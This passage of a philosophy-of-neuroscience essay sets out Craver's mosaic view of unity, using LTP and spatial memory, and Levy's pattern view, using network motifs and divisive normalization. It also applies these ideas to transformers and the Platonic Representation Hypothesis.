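The example simplifies real research by assuming that exactly one of the four explanations is correct, whereas a synapse may well change in several ways at once. If the true mechanism is missing from the list, the calculation will divide confidence among the wrong ones. Researchers also rarely have numbers like these, so they judge roughly how much a finding favors one candidate over another.

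### From the maze to the molecule

Craver's main case is spatial memory, the ability to learn one's way around a new place. In *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory*, Craver (2002) describes its mechanism as having roughly four levels and expects that number to change as research goes on.

The top level is the whole animal. A standard test is the Morris water maze, a round pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden just below the surface. Normal mice quickly learn to swim straight to the platform. The next level down is the hippocampus, where neurons called place cells each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. The spots overlap and cover the animal's surroundings, so many researchers think the hippocampus holds a kind of map.

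The level below the map consists of synapses and their long-term potentiation (LTP), the lasting strengthening mentioned earlier. *The Making of a Memory Mechanism* (Craver, 2003) explains how researchers produce LTP. They send a test pulse into the hippocampus and record the response of the receiving cells. Then they deliver a rapid burst of pulses, after which the same test pulse produces a much larger response. This increase can last for hours, days or even weeks. The synapse does not strengthen if they hold the receiving cell's voltage fixed during the burst, so LTP requires activity on both sides of the synapse.

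The molecules at the bottom level explain why. The sending cell releases the chemical glutamate, which binds to the receiving cell's NMDA receptors and makes each expose a pore. Magnesium ions block the pore while the receiving cell is at rest. When that cell depolarizes, the magnesium drifts out and calcium can flow in. The calcium starts a long series of reactions. In the short term, these probably increase the number or sensitivity of AMPA receptors, which also respond to glutamate. Over a longer period, the cell makes new proteins, which seem to change the structure of the synapse. Some researchers suspected that the sending cell also starts to release more glutamate. In 2002 Craver called this a plausible but incomplete sketch and noted there was no consensus about how LTP works.

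To fit LTP into such a hierarchy, researchers look up to find what it contributes to (the map) and down to find what produces it (receptors and ions). Both affect whether they take LTP seriously. Craver writes that without a role in some larger mechanism, LTP would be "no more than a curious laboratory phenomenon".

### Kinds of constraint

In the 2007 book, Craver sorts constraints by what they are about, and Miłkowski reproduces the list. Some constraints apply within one level and others between levels. The examples in this table are illustrative.

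| Kind of constraint | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Which things the mechanism can contain | These synapses use glutamate, so the receiving cell needs receptors for glutamate |
| Spatial | Size, shape, location, connections and compartments | A molecule that never reaches the synapse cannot act there |
| Temporal | Order, rate and duration | A change that fades in an hour cannot by itself maintain LTP for a week |
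| Active | What the components can do to one another | Calcium enters through the NMDA receptor only if the receiving cell depolarizes |
| Top-down accommodation | What parts must be able to do, given the behavior of the whole | If an animal remembers after one trial, some part must change after one trial |
| Bottom-up accommodation | What the whole can do, given its parts | A theory of memory cannot require synapses to change faster than their molecules act |

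Craver also lists mutual manipulability, his test for whether something is a component, among the constraints between levels.

Several kinds of constraint often work together. The roundworm *C. elegans* backs up when something touches its head. Biologists know all of its neurons and how they connect to each other and to the muscles. According to Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), this knowledge of anatomy and physiology constrains any explanation of the movement. The touch receptors must turn pressure into an electrical signal, and the signal must travel along existing connections from the touch neurons to the motor neurons. An explanation that requires a connection the worm lacks is ruled out, even if it predicts the worm's behavior well.

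Findings at a higher level can also guide the search at a lower one. Weiskopf retells Craver's example of researchers who found LTP in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, and so knew which cells' synapses to examine for its molecular mechanism. Their search led them to calcium. A reductionist can accept this as good research strategy, but on the mosaic view the anatomical finding is also part of the explanation, because it places the molecules inside the mechanism for memory.

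### Experiments that cross levels

Researchers connect levels by intervening at one and measuring at another. Craver describes three strategies for such interlevel experiments, each with its own typical weakness.

In an *activation* experiment, researchers have the whole system perform a task and record what its parts do. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky discovered place cells in the early 1970s by recording from neurons in the hippocampus while rats moved around a maze. Later researchers recorded from 70 to 150 cells at once and could predict a rat's path from the recordings. But the rat might not be using these cells to find its way. Some other process could be causing both the navigation and the firing.

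In *interference* experiments, researchers disable a part and look for effects on the whole. In 1996, groups at MIT, Columbia and Caltech published a series of experiments on mice in which they deleted a gene for the NMDA receptor in only one region of the hippocampus and took measurements at all four levels. The altered synapses did not show LTP under normal conditions, the place cells responded to larger and less sharply defined areas, and the mice swam around the pool at random. These results are hard to explain if the receptor plays no part in memory. But deleting a gene damages a cell, and the damage might have affected memory in a way unrelated to LTP.

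*Additive* experiments boost a part instead of disabling it. Young mice have more of one form of an NMDA receptor subunit, and older mice have more of another. In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues bred mice that kept producing more of the young form as adults. Their receptors passed more current, and their LTP resembled that of young animals. They also learned faster and remembered for longer than normal mice in tests of object recognition, fear and spatial memory. Accidental damage is unlikely to explain this improvement, although it could easily explain memory loss.

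So the strategies cover for one another, and Craver argues that their agreement makes the conclusion robust. The reasoning fits the earlier arithmetic. Suppose that another finding, from an independent method, also has a probability of 0.8 under the leading candidate and 0.2 under the other two. The leader's probability then rises from 0.67 to

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.72 ≈ 0.89.

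This holds only if the two findings are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. If a single error would produce both, the second adds very little evidence.

Craver argues that the three strategies are independent enough because they fail for different reasons, even though they all belong to the same multilevel theory. They are still less independent than two methods based on unrelated theories. An error in their shared assumptions, such as a wrong idea of what a water maze measures, could affect all three. Their agreement is good evidence that the results don't come from by-products or accidental damage, but weaker evidence that researchers have divided up memory correctly.

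### Which parts belong to the mechanism

An activation experiment goes from the whole to a part, and the other two strategies go from a part to the whole. Mutual manipulability, Craver's usual test for components, requires success in both directions. The 2007 book adds that a part is irrelevant if researchers can change neither the whole through the part nor the part through the whole. Craver also uses mutual manipulability to dismiss mere correlates, such as the change in brain blood flow that many scans detect when someone performs a mental task. According to a passage that Baumgartner and Casini (2025) quote in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, preventing the increase in blood flow would not prevent the person from performing the task.

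Critics pointed out a logical problem with the test soon after philosophers began to use it widely. Craver took his idea of an intervention from James Woodward, a philosopher of causation. An ideal intervention on one thing, made to learn its effect on another, must not affect the other by a separate route. To test whether a barometer causes storms, for instance, an experimenter should move the needle by hand and not change the air pressure. Nobody can meet this requirement when the two things are a whole and its own parts. Any change in a mouse's navigation *is* a change in some of the mouse's parts, so whatever alters the navigation also alters parts directly.

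Craver and colleagues accepted that the test needed repair. They now describe a phenomenon as a process with an input and an output. For the worm, the input is the tap on the head and the output is the backward movement. Researchers can intervene on the input in the ordinary way, and the components are whatever lies causally between input and output. As Baumgartner and Casini set it out, the new test requires three experimental results:

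- When researchers supply the input but block the part, the output changes or fails to appear.
- When they stimulate the part, the output appears.
- When they supply the input and the output follows, they also detect the part's activity.

A matching condition also requires that the activity researchers block or stimulate be of the same kind as the activity they detect in the normally working system, and that its strength fall in an overlapping range. This excludes cases in which a huge artificial jolt to a cell produces a movement that the cell would never normally cause.

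The spatial memory experiments of the 1990s did not fully meet the matching condition. The activation experiments recorded place cell firing, while the interference and additive experiments altered NMDA receptors and LTP. To match them, researchers had to give an animal a normal learning task and detect LTP. Miłkowski cites a 2006 study of this kind, in which Jonathan Whitlock and co-workers reported that single-trial learning induces LTP in the hippocampus.

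A component can fail the new test if it has a backup, so an interference experiment that finds no effect doesn't show that the part is irrelevant. Each human kidney can regulate the concentration of blood plasma by itself, so removing one may have no effect. Memory seems to have backups as well. Early studies suggested that the enzyme PKMζ maintains memories, because a substance meant to block it disrupted established memories. Later work cast doubt on both the enzyme's role and the blocker's precision. In 2016, researchers found that mutant mice without PKMζ compensate for its absence.

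Baumgartner and Casini think the repair gives up too much. Mutual manipulability was supposed to identify a special relation between parts and wholes, distinct from causation, but the new test detects only ordinary causes between an input and an output. It also no longer provides a criterion for when something is not a component. The first loss matters little for the unity of neuroscience, because fields can constrain a shared mechanism whether its parts relate to the whole by causal betweenness or in some other way. The second is more serious, because constraints are supposed to exclude things. Without a test for irrelevance, researchers have to argue case by case that a part does nothing, for example by ruling out backups one at a time.

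### Why the history does not look like a reduction

Bickle once described the LTP research program as an "accomplished psychoneural reduction" of memory consolidation (the process by which memories become stable) to changes at synapses. Craver examined the program's history and found it messier than this description suggests.

Researchers had been strengthening synapses in the hippocampus with bursts of electrical pulses since the 1950s. They were studying the hippocampus because of its role in epilepsy and because it was a convenient model of how the cortex is organized. At first they used the effect as a laboratory tool, and some reported it as a curiosity. Terje Lømo published a short report of it in 1966, before he met Tim Bliss. In the popular version of the story, Bliss and Lømo discovered the effect, LTP, in 1973 because they knew the hippocampus was important for memory and went looking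 there for a synapse that could store information. The hippocampus had been linked to memory by a patient known as H.M., who could no longer remember new facts and events after surgeons removed it to treat his epilepsy.

Connecting LTP with memory was a separate step, and researchers in the 1960s did it in at least three ways. Some identified the strengthening of synapses with learning, as a reductionist would. Others treated it as an analogy or a model of learning. By 1973 a mechanistic version had taken hold, which treated the strengthening as one *component* of the mechanism for learning or memory. This version gave different fields their own tasks. Physiologists could look for ways to produce LTP more reliably, biochemists could look for the molecules involved, and psychologists could study what an animal loses without it.

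Craver concludes that reduction misdescribes the direction of the research. Memory researchers found something at a middle level and extended their explanation upwards and downwards from there, whereas reducing memory would have meant starting with a theory of memory and looking downwards for its basis. The researchers often had different goals and even different ideas about what counts as an explanation, but a shared mechanism, more than any relation between the meanings of their theoretical terms, allowed them to combine their results.

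The historical argument is convincing about how the research developed. It is weaker against Oppenheim and Putnam's claim that a theory of the parts could, in principle, eventually explain everything the higher-level theory explains, because people can discover a reduction by a roundabout route. To answer that claim, Craver needs his other point, that LTP does not explain memory until researchers have placed it in the hippocampus and connected it to behavior. A complete theory of the molecules in one synapse would leave out the connections through which its strengthening affects a swimming mouse's behavior. A reductionist could include the arrangement of all the other cells in the lower-level theory, but that theory would then have to incorporate what anatomists and physiologists found out about the larger structures.

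### Fitting models together

In Miłkowski's summary, Craver and the philosopher of biology Lindley Darden distinguish three ways to integrate accounts of mechanisms. *Simple* integration combines accounts at the same level, as when researchers study successive stages of vision separately and then join them into a longer process. *Interlevel* integration adds an account of a part or a larger whole, as when someone traces the ability to recognize a pattern to a mechanism in the visual cortex. *Intertemporal* integration places a mechanism within another that runs on a different timescale. For instance, a much slower mechanism of development produces the mechanism that lets an adult see colors.

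LTP does not fit neatly under any of these. Researchers have many incomplete models of it, which cover different components and properties and constrain one another without merging into a single model. Miłkowski therefore proposes changing Craver's definition so that constraints act on *models* of mechanisms rather than directly on the space of possible mechanisms.

One of his reasons is that scientists often use deliberately unrealistic models. A model with frictionless motion describes something physically impossible, so it isn't in the space of possible mechanisms, but it can still be very useful. Another is that some constraints, such as "causes explain effects and not vice versa", are rules about what makes a good explanation rather than empirical findings.

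He borrows a way to make this precise from the philosopher Paul Thagard. Researchers have a set of items, such as findings and models, that they can accept or reject. A positive constraint between two items is satisfied if they accept both or reject both, and a negative constraint is satisfied if they accept just one. Each constraint has a weight, and the aim is to satisfy as much total weight as possible. Say that finding *F* supports model *P* with weight 3 and model *Q* with weight 1, while *P* and *Q* conflict with weight 2. If everyone accepts *F*, the options are:

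- accept *P* and reject *Q*: 3 + 2 = 5
- accept both models: 3 + 1 = 4
- accept *Q* and reject *P*: 1 + 2 = 3
- reject both models: 0

The best choice is to accept *P* alone. With *n* items there are 2ⁿ ways to divide them, so for larger sets researchers would need approximate methods. They would also need another source for the weights, which the scheme doesn't supply. Unlike Craver's version, the scheme can include simplified models and rules of method. But the probabilities in Craver's version have a clearer meaning, since they concern which mechanism is present.

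Miłkowski also gives an example of failed integration. Mirror neurons, which neuroscientists in Parma found in macaques in the 1990s, fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform a similar one. Researchers later used them to explain empathy, language and much else. In 2006 Jorge Ponseti and colleagues showed photographs of aroused genitals to exclusively heterosexual and exclusively homosexual people in a brain scanner. The ventral premotor cortex, a region associated with mirror neurons, responded differently to the preferred sex. Ponseti's team suggested that seeing the genitals triggers representations of sexual behavior, and that the pattern of responses is a marker of sexual orientation.

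This account is consistent with the existence of mirror neurons, but Miłkowski argues that they add nothing to it. The scans showed a correlation, and nobody had disrupted the region to see whether arousal changed. An earlier study had found the strongest response to sexual images in a different region, the claustrum, which Ponseti and colleagues did not examine. Miłkowski adds that if mirror neurons respond to actions that the observer also performs, one might expect them to respond to the observer's own sex, whatever the person's orientation. This last objection depends on how literally one takes the matching of actions, but the others are enough to support his conclusion. The mirror neuron hypothesis made no candidate mechanism for sexual arousal much more or less probable, like the invented finding that had a probability of 0.5 under every surviving candidate.

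### Convenience and real causes

The mosaic view depends on fields studying the same mechanism, so it matters whether mechanisms are real or just convenient descriptions. Valerie Gray Hardcastle, who reviewed the 2007 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thought Craver wavered on this. On her reading, he allows scientists to stop at a higher level because it is more useful for prediction and control, even if the actual causes are at a lower level. But he also holds that mechanisms actually produce the phenomenon. Hardcastle argues that if they do, ease of understanding is no reason to stop above the level of the actual causes.

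Much of the tension disappears once we separate the choice of a question from its answer. Depending on their interests, biologists can ask why a worm backs up or how one of its neurons fires. Whether a particular neuron contributes to the backing up is still a matter of fact, which they can test by removing the neuron and checking whether the worm responds differently. Leaving out the ions doesn't make an explanation in terms of neurons false.

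Hardcastle is right that Craver can't stay neutral about which levels have causes. The mosaic view depends on higher-level causes being real. If causes existed only at the lowest level, "the tap made the worm back up" would be shorthand for a claim about that level, and so would most of the mosaic. Craver and colleagues say that higher-level causes are real, and they cite the 2007 book as an earlier defense. But they reject causation between a whole and its own parts. For example, an electrical signal in a neuron doesn't cause its own rising phase, because the rising phase is part of the signal. The tap and the backing up are separate events, so the tap can cause the backing up.

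In 2022 Craver and two co-authors wrote that whether a causal structure counts as part of a mechanism depends partly on "a conceptual decision made at the beginning" about how to specify the phenomenon. So two fields share a mechanism only if they have specified the phenomenon in the same way, and whether they have done so for memory is disputed.

### One mechanism for memory, or several

LTP has remained central to neuroscience. Rodríguez-Moreno and Paulsen, writing sixty years after Lømo's first report, count it among the most studied forms of synaptic change and say that such changes help create memories. It is less clear whether LTP also remains the best example of mosaic unity. Najenson (2023), in *LTP Revisited*, argues that the mosaic view misses the main reason neuroscientists value LTP.

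The disagreement starts with a constraint that Craver himself proposed. People remember a single event almost at once, while habits take much longer to form, and the two kinds of memory also fade at different rates. Craver reasoned that if changes at synapses underlie both, those changes should differ in timing too. He concluded that neuroscientists had made a "lumping error" by treating several mechanisms as one. Evidence from the striatum, a brain region involved in habits and skills, also supports splitting them. Researchers strengthen synapses there with different patterns of stimulation than they use in the hippocampus, and striatal cells have receptors for dopamine. Sullivan, another philosopher, argues that laboratories with different procedures may not be studying the same phenomenon.

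Najenson sees this as a misunderstanding of what the synaptic hypothesis explains. Many neuroscientists call the hypothesis unifying because the same kind of change appears in many forms of memory, across different tasks, brain regions and species. He distinguishes two ways an explanation can be general. *Scope* is the number of phenomena or mechanisms a model applies to, and *breadth* is the range of circumstances in which a causal relation holds. His argument rests mainly on breadth.

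For example, an animal can learn to fear a sound or to fear a place. Blocking the stabilization of synapses impairs both kinds of learning, while damage to the hippocampus affects the fear of places. Synapses thus causally affect memory in more circumstances than the hippocampus does. For this reason, Najenson regards synaptic change as the primary mechanism of memory formation, though not the only one. He denies that this brings back reduction, because one can't explain memory by synapses alone.

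He also thinks the synaptic hypothesis explains some of the differences that led Craver to split it. Many synapses get stronger if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, and weaker if the order is reversed. Researchers used this rule to produce both strengthening and weakening in the striatum. They successfully applied an idea about one kind of synapse to another, which would be surprising if the two had nothing important in common.

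The evidence here connects similar mechanisms in different hierarchies instead of different levels within one hierarchy. Najenson says the mosaic view therefore misses "the pattern for the pieces". Levy (2016), in *The unity of neuroscience*, likewise looks for unity in recurring explanations.

Najenson considers two readings of the conflict. On the strong reading, Craver's constraints imply that no single synaptic mechanism exists, so the mosaic view cannot account for the power of the hypothesis even in principle. On the weak reading, researchers are balancing different goals, such as a complete account of one kind of memory or a compact account of many, and can keep a separate model for each goal.

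The weak reading seems more plausible, because Craver's definition of a constraint doesn't require the evidence to come from a different level. A finding about the hippocampus can be a constraint if it makes one mechanism in the striatum more probable than another. But this works only to the extent that the two kinds of synapse are alike, which researchers have to test separately. Craver also denies that a model becomes a better explanation by applying to more cases. On his view, a good account of memory in rodents would not improve if it also fit primates. Najenson's strongest point is that when a relation holds across species, researchers can learn which details of the mechanism can vary without affecting memory, which they couldn't learn from rodents alone.

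## The pattern view: unity through explanations that recur

Scientists can understand two mechanisms thoroughly without finding anything the two have in common. Suppose physiologists, chemists and psychologists work out how a rat remembers a maze, while other teams work out how its brainstem controls breathing. Each project could achieve mosaic unity, because its findings constrain one mechanism. But Levy thinks mosaic unity is too minimal an ideal, because fields can cooperate in this way without sharing any concepts or principles.

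The comparison understates how hard it is to achieve mosaic unity. In the mirror neuron account of sexual arousal, for example, the findings were compatible but constrained nothing. But Levy is right about the scope of the mosaic view. Constraints tie together the explanation of a single mechanism, and Craver would be satisfied with a neuroscience made up of many separate mosaics, even if nobody learned anything about breathing from the maze project.

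Levy wants neuroscientists to look for a few causal patterns that recur and explain many phenomena. The same pattern might appear among molecules in a cell, among neurons in a worm and among regions of a human brain. Levy also has doubts about mechanistic levels, and he calls this view "flat" because the patterns do not depend on any ranking of levels. He offers it as a working hypothesis, as Oppenheim and Putnam did with reduction.

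### Three candidate patterns

One of his examples is the network motif, a small arrangement of connections that recurs in a larger network. *Only Connect* (2004) compares motifs to traffic between three cities all joined by two-lane roads. There are 13 possible arrangements, depending on which way the traffic flows. Sporns and Kötter (2004), in *Motifs in Brain Networks*, searched maps of brain anatomy and found that a small set of motifs was significantly overrepresented. They also used a computer to search for networks that maximize the number of different activity patterns possible within motifs, and the resulting networks resembled real brains on a broad range of measures.

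The *feed-forward loop* shows how a motif can explain a circuit's behavior. Neuron A excites neurons B and C, and B also excites C. Suppose C fires only while it receives both signals, and the route through B takes 20 milliseconds longer than the direct one. If A is active for 10 milliseconds, its direct signal ends before B's arrives, so C stays silent. If A is active for 100 milliseconds, C starts firing after about 20 milliseconds. The loop therefore filters out brief signals and passes on lasting ones. Genes in bacteria form similar loops, with much longer delays.

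What the loop does depends on its wiring and also on which connections excite, which inhibit, and how long each takes. If B inhibits C, and A's direct signal is enough to make C fire, then C responds immediately and stops 20 milliseconds later, so this version of the loop marks the *start* of a signal. Counting motifs in an anatomical map is therefore only a first step toward explaining what a circuit does.

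Levy's next example is the canonical neural computation, an operation that many parts of the brain perform. The best-studied candidate is divisive normalization, in which the combined activity of a group of neurons scales down the response of each one. For two neurons with inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, a simple version is

*R*₁ = *x*₁² / (1 + *x*₁² + *x*₂²),

and the response *R*₂ has *x*₂² on top instead.

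| Input to neuron 1 | Input to neuron 2 | Response of neuron 1 | Response of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Doubling both inputs hardly changes the responses, and their ratio stays at nine to one. The responses therefore show which input is stronger, and by how much, but depend little on the overall strength. The neurons also compete, so an input of 1 produces a response of 0.50 by itself but only 0.09 next to an input of 3.

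Equations of this form fit responses in different systems. In a fruit fly's brain, a neuron that responds to one odor responds less when a second odor is present, even if the second odor alone has no effect on it. Light-sensitive cells in the eye adjust to background brightness in a similar way. In monkeys, some neurons that represent the reward for an eye movement respond less when the alternatives become more rewarding.

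The last example, "sparsify", is the design principle of representing information with few active neurons, because neural signals use energy. Suppose there are 100 neurons, each either on or off. If exactly one is on, there are 100 possible messages, or about 6.6 bits of information for one active neuron. If exactly 50 are on, there are about 10²⁹ possible messages, or 96 bits, which is only 1.9 bits per active neuron. The sparse code therefore carries less information in total but more per active neuron. Of the three examples, this one is the least obviously a causal structure. It identifies a benefit, but a full explanation would also have to show how evolution or learning produced sparse coding in the brain.

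### Why a shared equation is not enough

In the 1980s, the philosopher Philip Kitcher developed an older version of the idea that explanation works by unifying. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes it, scientists explain by reusing a few argument patterns to derive many conclusions. A pattern is like a form with blanks. For example, "Organisms with two copies of A develop P" becomes a claim about sickle-cell anemia when someone fills in the right gene variant for A and the disease for P. A pattern is more *stringent* if it restricts more what can go in the blanks. The best set of patterns is small and stringent and yields many conclusions.

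Kitcher hoped to derive causation from unification. One can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Kitcher argued that this is because we already explain the sizes of things by how they originated and developed. This pattern also covers objects without shadows, so adding a shadow pattern would make our explanations less unified. Critics replied that Newton's laws let astronomers calculate the planets' future positions from their present ones, and the present positions from the future ones equally well. The two kinds of derivation seem equally unified, yet we normally think that the present causes the future and not the reverse.

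Levy avoids this problem by starting from causes. On his view, a shared equation unifies two phenomena only if they also share a causal structure. For example, a weight bouncing on a spring and a current alternating in a simple electrical circuit obey equations of the same form, but one involves stretching metal and the other moving charge. Someone who noticed the match could reuse a calculation from one for the other, but would not have found a common cause.

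It is hard to say when two causal structures are the same. Pal, Rawat and colleagues (2026) still call normalization canonical in *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, but describe it as a computational-level account that various mechanisms can implement. Inhibition through the neurotransmitter GABA seems to perform the division in the fly's odor system, but it appears to play little or no part in some essential aspects of normalization in the visual cortex of mammals.

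One could answer that the fly and the monkey share a more abstract causal structure, in which driving a neuron's neighbors reduces its response. Experimenters can test this causal claim by stimulating the neighbors, but it doesn't specify where the suppressing signal comes from. In a feedforward circuit, the signal branches off before it reaches the neurons that respond. In a feedback circuit, it comes from those neurons' own output. Silencing the neighbors' output would therefore remove the suppression in the feedback circuit but not in the feedforward one, even if the same equation fit both circuits in ordinary conditions.

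Even within the first visual area of the macaque cortex, *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* reports clear differences between local circuits in the scale, tuning and timing of normalization. In human brain scans, *Normalization by orientation-tuned surround in human V1-V3* (Fang, Bloem and colleagues, 2023) found that the classical model could not account for the relative responses to straight parallel lines and curved ones. It proposes a form of normalization in which suppression from the surroundings depends on the orientation of the lines.

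Such repairs may well be correct, but they make the pattern less stringent in Kitcher's sense. If researchers can choose a new exponent, a new group of neighbors and a new delay for every brain area, "normalization" imposes few restrictions, and finding it everywhere is weaker evidence of unity.

The circuit theory of Pal and colleagues explains more with normalization by proposing a specific mechanism. They model two visual areas that send signals to each other, with normalization working through loops within each area. With a single set of parameters, the model reproduces several findings from macaques that the bare equation does not address, such as brain rhythms that become faster when an image has more contrast. Removing normalization from the model eliminates the peaks that correspond to these rhythms. The theory is much closer to the explanatory pattern Levy wants, but so far it covers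 only the visual cortex and doesn't show that flies work the same way.

Because the patterns are causal, neuroscientists have to check each mechanism for a given pattern, which requires constraints from anatomy, physiology and behavior. Levy therefore thinks his view is compatible with Craver's. A science could have mosaic unity within its mechanisms and pattern unity across them. He rejects settling for mosaic unity when more may be available, though he admits that the findings of neuroscience may not support his hope for more.

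### The search for a canonical cortical circuit

Neuroscientists have spent decades looking for a recurring pattern in the cerebral cortex, the outer sheet of the brain. The cortex contributes to vision, movement, language and planning, yet it looks much the same everywhere. An often-cited count published in 1980 found about 110 neurons in a section of cortex 30 micrometers across in most areas of several mammals, but about 270 in the primary visual cortex. Later researchers disputed the count, but a 2013 replication confirmed most of it. Because the cortex is so uniform, it may use one circuit for everything. Plebe (2018), in *The search of “canonical” explanations for the cerebral cortex*, traces this idea over forty years and concludes that every version has failed to explain how such a uniform structure can do so many things.

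David Marr made the first attempt in 1970, before his work on levels of analysis. He started from mathematics, asking how any creature could learn to classify things, such as different poodles, from features that tend to occur together. He then looked for cells that might carry out each step. Plebe calls the attempt hopeless, because too many circuits could perform the same task and little was known about the real one. Marr soon criticized searching for a general theory before working on particular problems.

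Later proposals stayed closer to the anatomy. In 1989 Rodney Douglas, Kevan Martin and a colleague introduced a "canonical microcircuit" with three populations of cells, two that excite and one that inhibits. They set its parameters from recordings in a cat's visual cortex. The model explained how the cortex amplifies a weak input and why activity outlasts the pulse that started it, but not why one part of the cortex processes vision and another hearing.

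Another group built a simulated network of about 500 neurons with connections in the same proportions as in real cortex. On simple tasks, such as telling two sequences of signals apart, it did better than a network with randomly scrambled connections. But it did almost no better than a scrambled network in which each neuron kept its original *number* of connections. At least for these tasks, most of the benefit did not depend on the detailed circuit.

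Researchers rerouted nerve fibers from the eyes of newborn ferrets so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex. That region developed clusters of neurons tuned to the orientation of lines, much like those in visual cortex, and the animals could use it to see. This suggests that the two regions start out with something in common. But the connections themselves had reorganized, so a fixed circuit that merely receives different inputs cannot fully explain the result. Plebe blames the failures on the neglect of development, since all the models after Marr's described only the adult cortex.

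Some researchers gave up on a common circuit and looked for common computations. Kouh and Poggio, whose work Plebe discusses, proposed a single equation for the response *y* of a neuron to inputs *x*ᵢ with weights *w*ᵢ:

*y* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ^*p* / (*k* + (Σ *x*ᵢ^*q*)^*r*).

Different exponents give different operations. With *p* = 2, *q* = 2 and *r* = 1, the equation normalizes. If *r* = 0, the denominator is constant and the neuron adds up squared inputs. With *p* = 3, *q* = 2 and *r* = 1, the equation roughly picks out the largest input. For inputs of 3 and 1, weights of 1 and *k* = 0, this gives (27 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 2.8, which is close to 3. The exponents do not correspond to anything in the brain. By Levy's standard, the equation unifies the formulas without showing that the operations share a causal structure. Plebe goes further and denies that canonical computations explain anything until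 someone describes the parts and activities that carry them out.

This history counts against a single pattern for the whole cortex, but Levy needs only a modest number of patterns, each with many uses. In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) noted that there was still no consensus on whether a canonical circuit exists. They asked whether the search for one was misguided and suggested looking for a broad array of reusable computations instead. Their proposal is closer to the pattern view, but a broader array provides less unity.

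### What would count as a pattern in artificial networks

A transformer poses a puzzle similar to the one posed by the cortex. Its layers repeat nearly the same design, yet after training it can translate, do arithmetic and write programs. People who study transformers can watch the differences develop, unlike researchers who study the canonical circuit.

Some structures recur because engineers put them there. Many transformers divide a layer's activations by a measure of their size. If a layer contained only the activations 3 and 1, dividing by their root mean square of 2.24 would give 1.34 and 0.45, and doubling both activations would give the same results. This resembles normalization in the brain, and it may explain similar effects in many models. But because engineers habitually build it in, its presence is not evidence of what networks learn.

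For a learned pattern, researchers would want to find the same causal structure in separately trained networks, preferably ones with different designs and training data. The same intervention should have the same kind of effect in each network, and the structure should explain more than one behavior. Induction heads, which are attention heads that help language models continue repeated sequences, are an obvious candidate.

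Patterns may also recur in training. One candidate is the feedback process that keeps different kinds of network at the edge of stability. Advocates of learning mechanics treat it as part of a future single theory, but it would be just as good an example of Levy's unity if no one ever developed that theory.

### Do different networks represent data alike?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a more ambitious claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It says that as networks become larger and more capable, they converge on the same way of representing the world, even when some learn from images and others from text. To test this, researchers show a vision model a set of pictures and a language model the matching captions, then compare how the two models arrange the items in their activation spaces.

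Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the answer depends on the measure. Some measures are *global* and compare the overall geometry of the two arrangements. Others are *local*, such as one that finds each item's ten nearest neighbors in each model and counts how many appear in both sets.

Larger models can score higher on global measures even if their representations are unrelated. With a fixed number of pictures, wider layers produce more similarity by chance. Depth can also raise the score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the best match between the deeper models tends to be higher by chance. The local measure is far less sensitive to width. With 1,024 items, two unrelated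 models of any width share on average 10/1,023, or about 1%, of each item's ten nearest neighbors.

To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that a picture of a dog might go with a caption about a bridge. They recomputed the similarity many times, including the choice of the best layers, and used a high value from these shuffled results as a threshold *τ*. For measures with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

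(observed score − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*),

or zero if the observed score is below *τ*. To take invented numbers, suppose a small pair of models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large pair scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45. The raw score rises with size, but the corrected score falls from 0.14 to 0.09.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of data as the original work. Before the correction, a common global measure had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer increased systematically with size. For the shared-neighbors measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed about *which* items are close together, but not about how far apart they are. Comparing language models with video models gave similar results if the video models were large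 enough.

So the evidence supports a more limited convergence than originally hypothesized, and it weakens one of the regularities that Simon and colleagues cite in favor of a single theory. The remaining similarity between local neighborhoods is not yet a recurring pattern in Levy's sense, because two networks could both place poodles near terriers using different circuits, just as two brain areas could fit the same equation with different mechanisms. The shared neighborhoods still need an explanation. Earlier researchers suggested similar training data, scale and objectives as possible causes, but Gröger and colleagues leave open why local neighborhoods converge when the global geometry does not.

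## The pluralist view: many partial models and no overall fit

Craver expects findings about one mechanism to build up a single description of it, and Levy hopes that a few patterns will recur in many mechanisms. Pluralists think both expect more order than complex systems have. Scientists may end up with several good models of the same thing, which overlap in some places, conflict in others and never merge.

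### Two kinds of filter

The philosopher Catherine Stinson (2013), in *Cognitive Mechanisms and Computational Models*, compares two lines of research that both use the words "channel" and "filter". Neurophysiologists use them to describe the membrane of a neuron, and psychologists to describe attention.

The neurophysiologists meant real structures. Early diagrams of the sodium channel showed its gate as a vague blob because nobody knew what it looked like. Researchers then proposed at least a dozen ways a gate might work. It might swing, slide, twist or pinch shut, or a ball on a chain might plug the hole. One of the sodium channel's two gates turned out to work like the ball and chain. The vague sketch became a detailed description of parts, as one would expect on the mosaic view.

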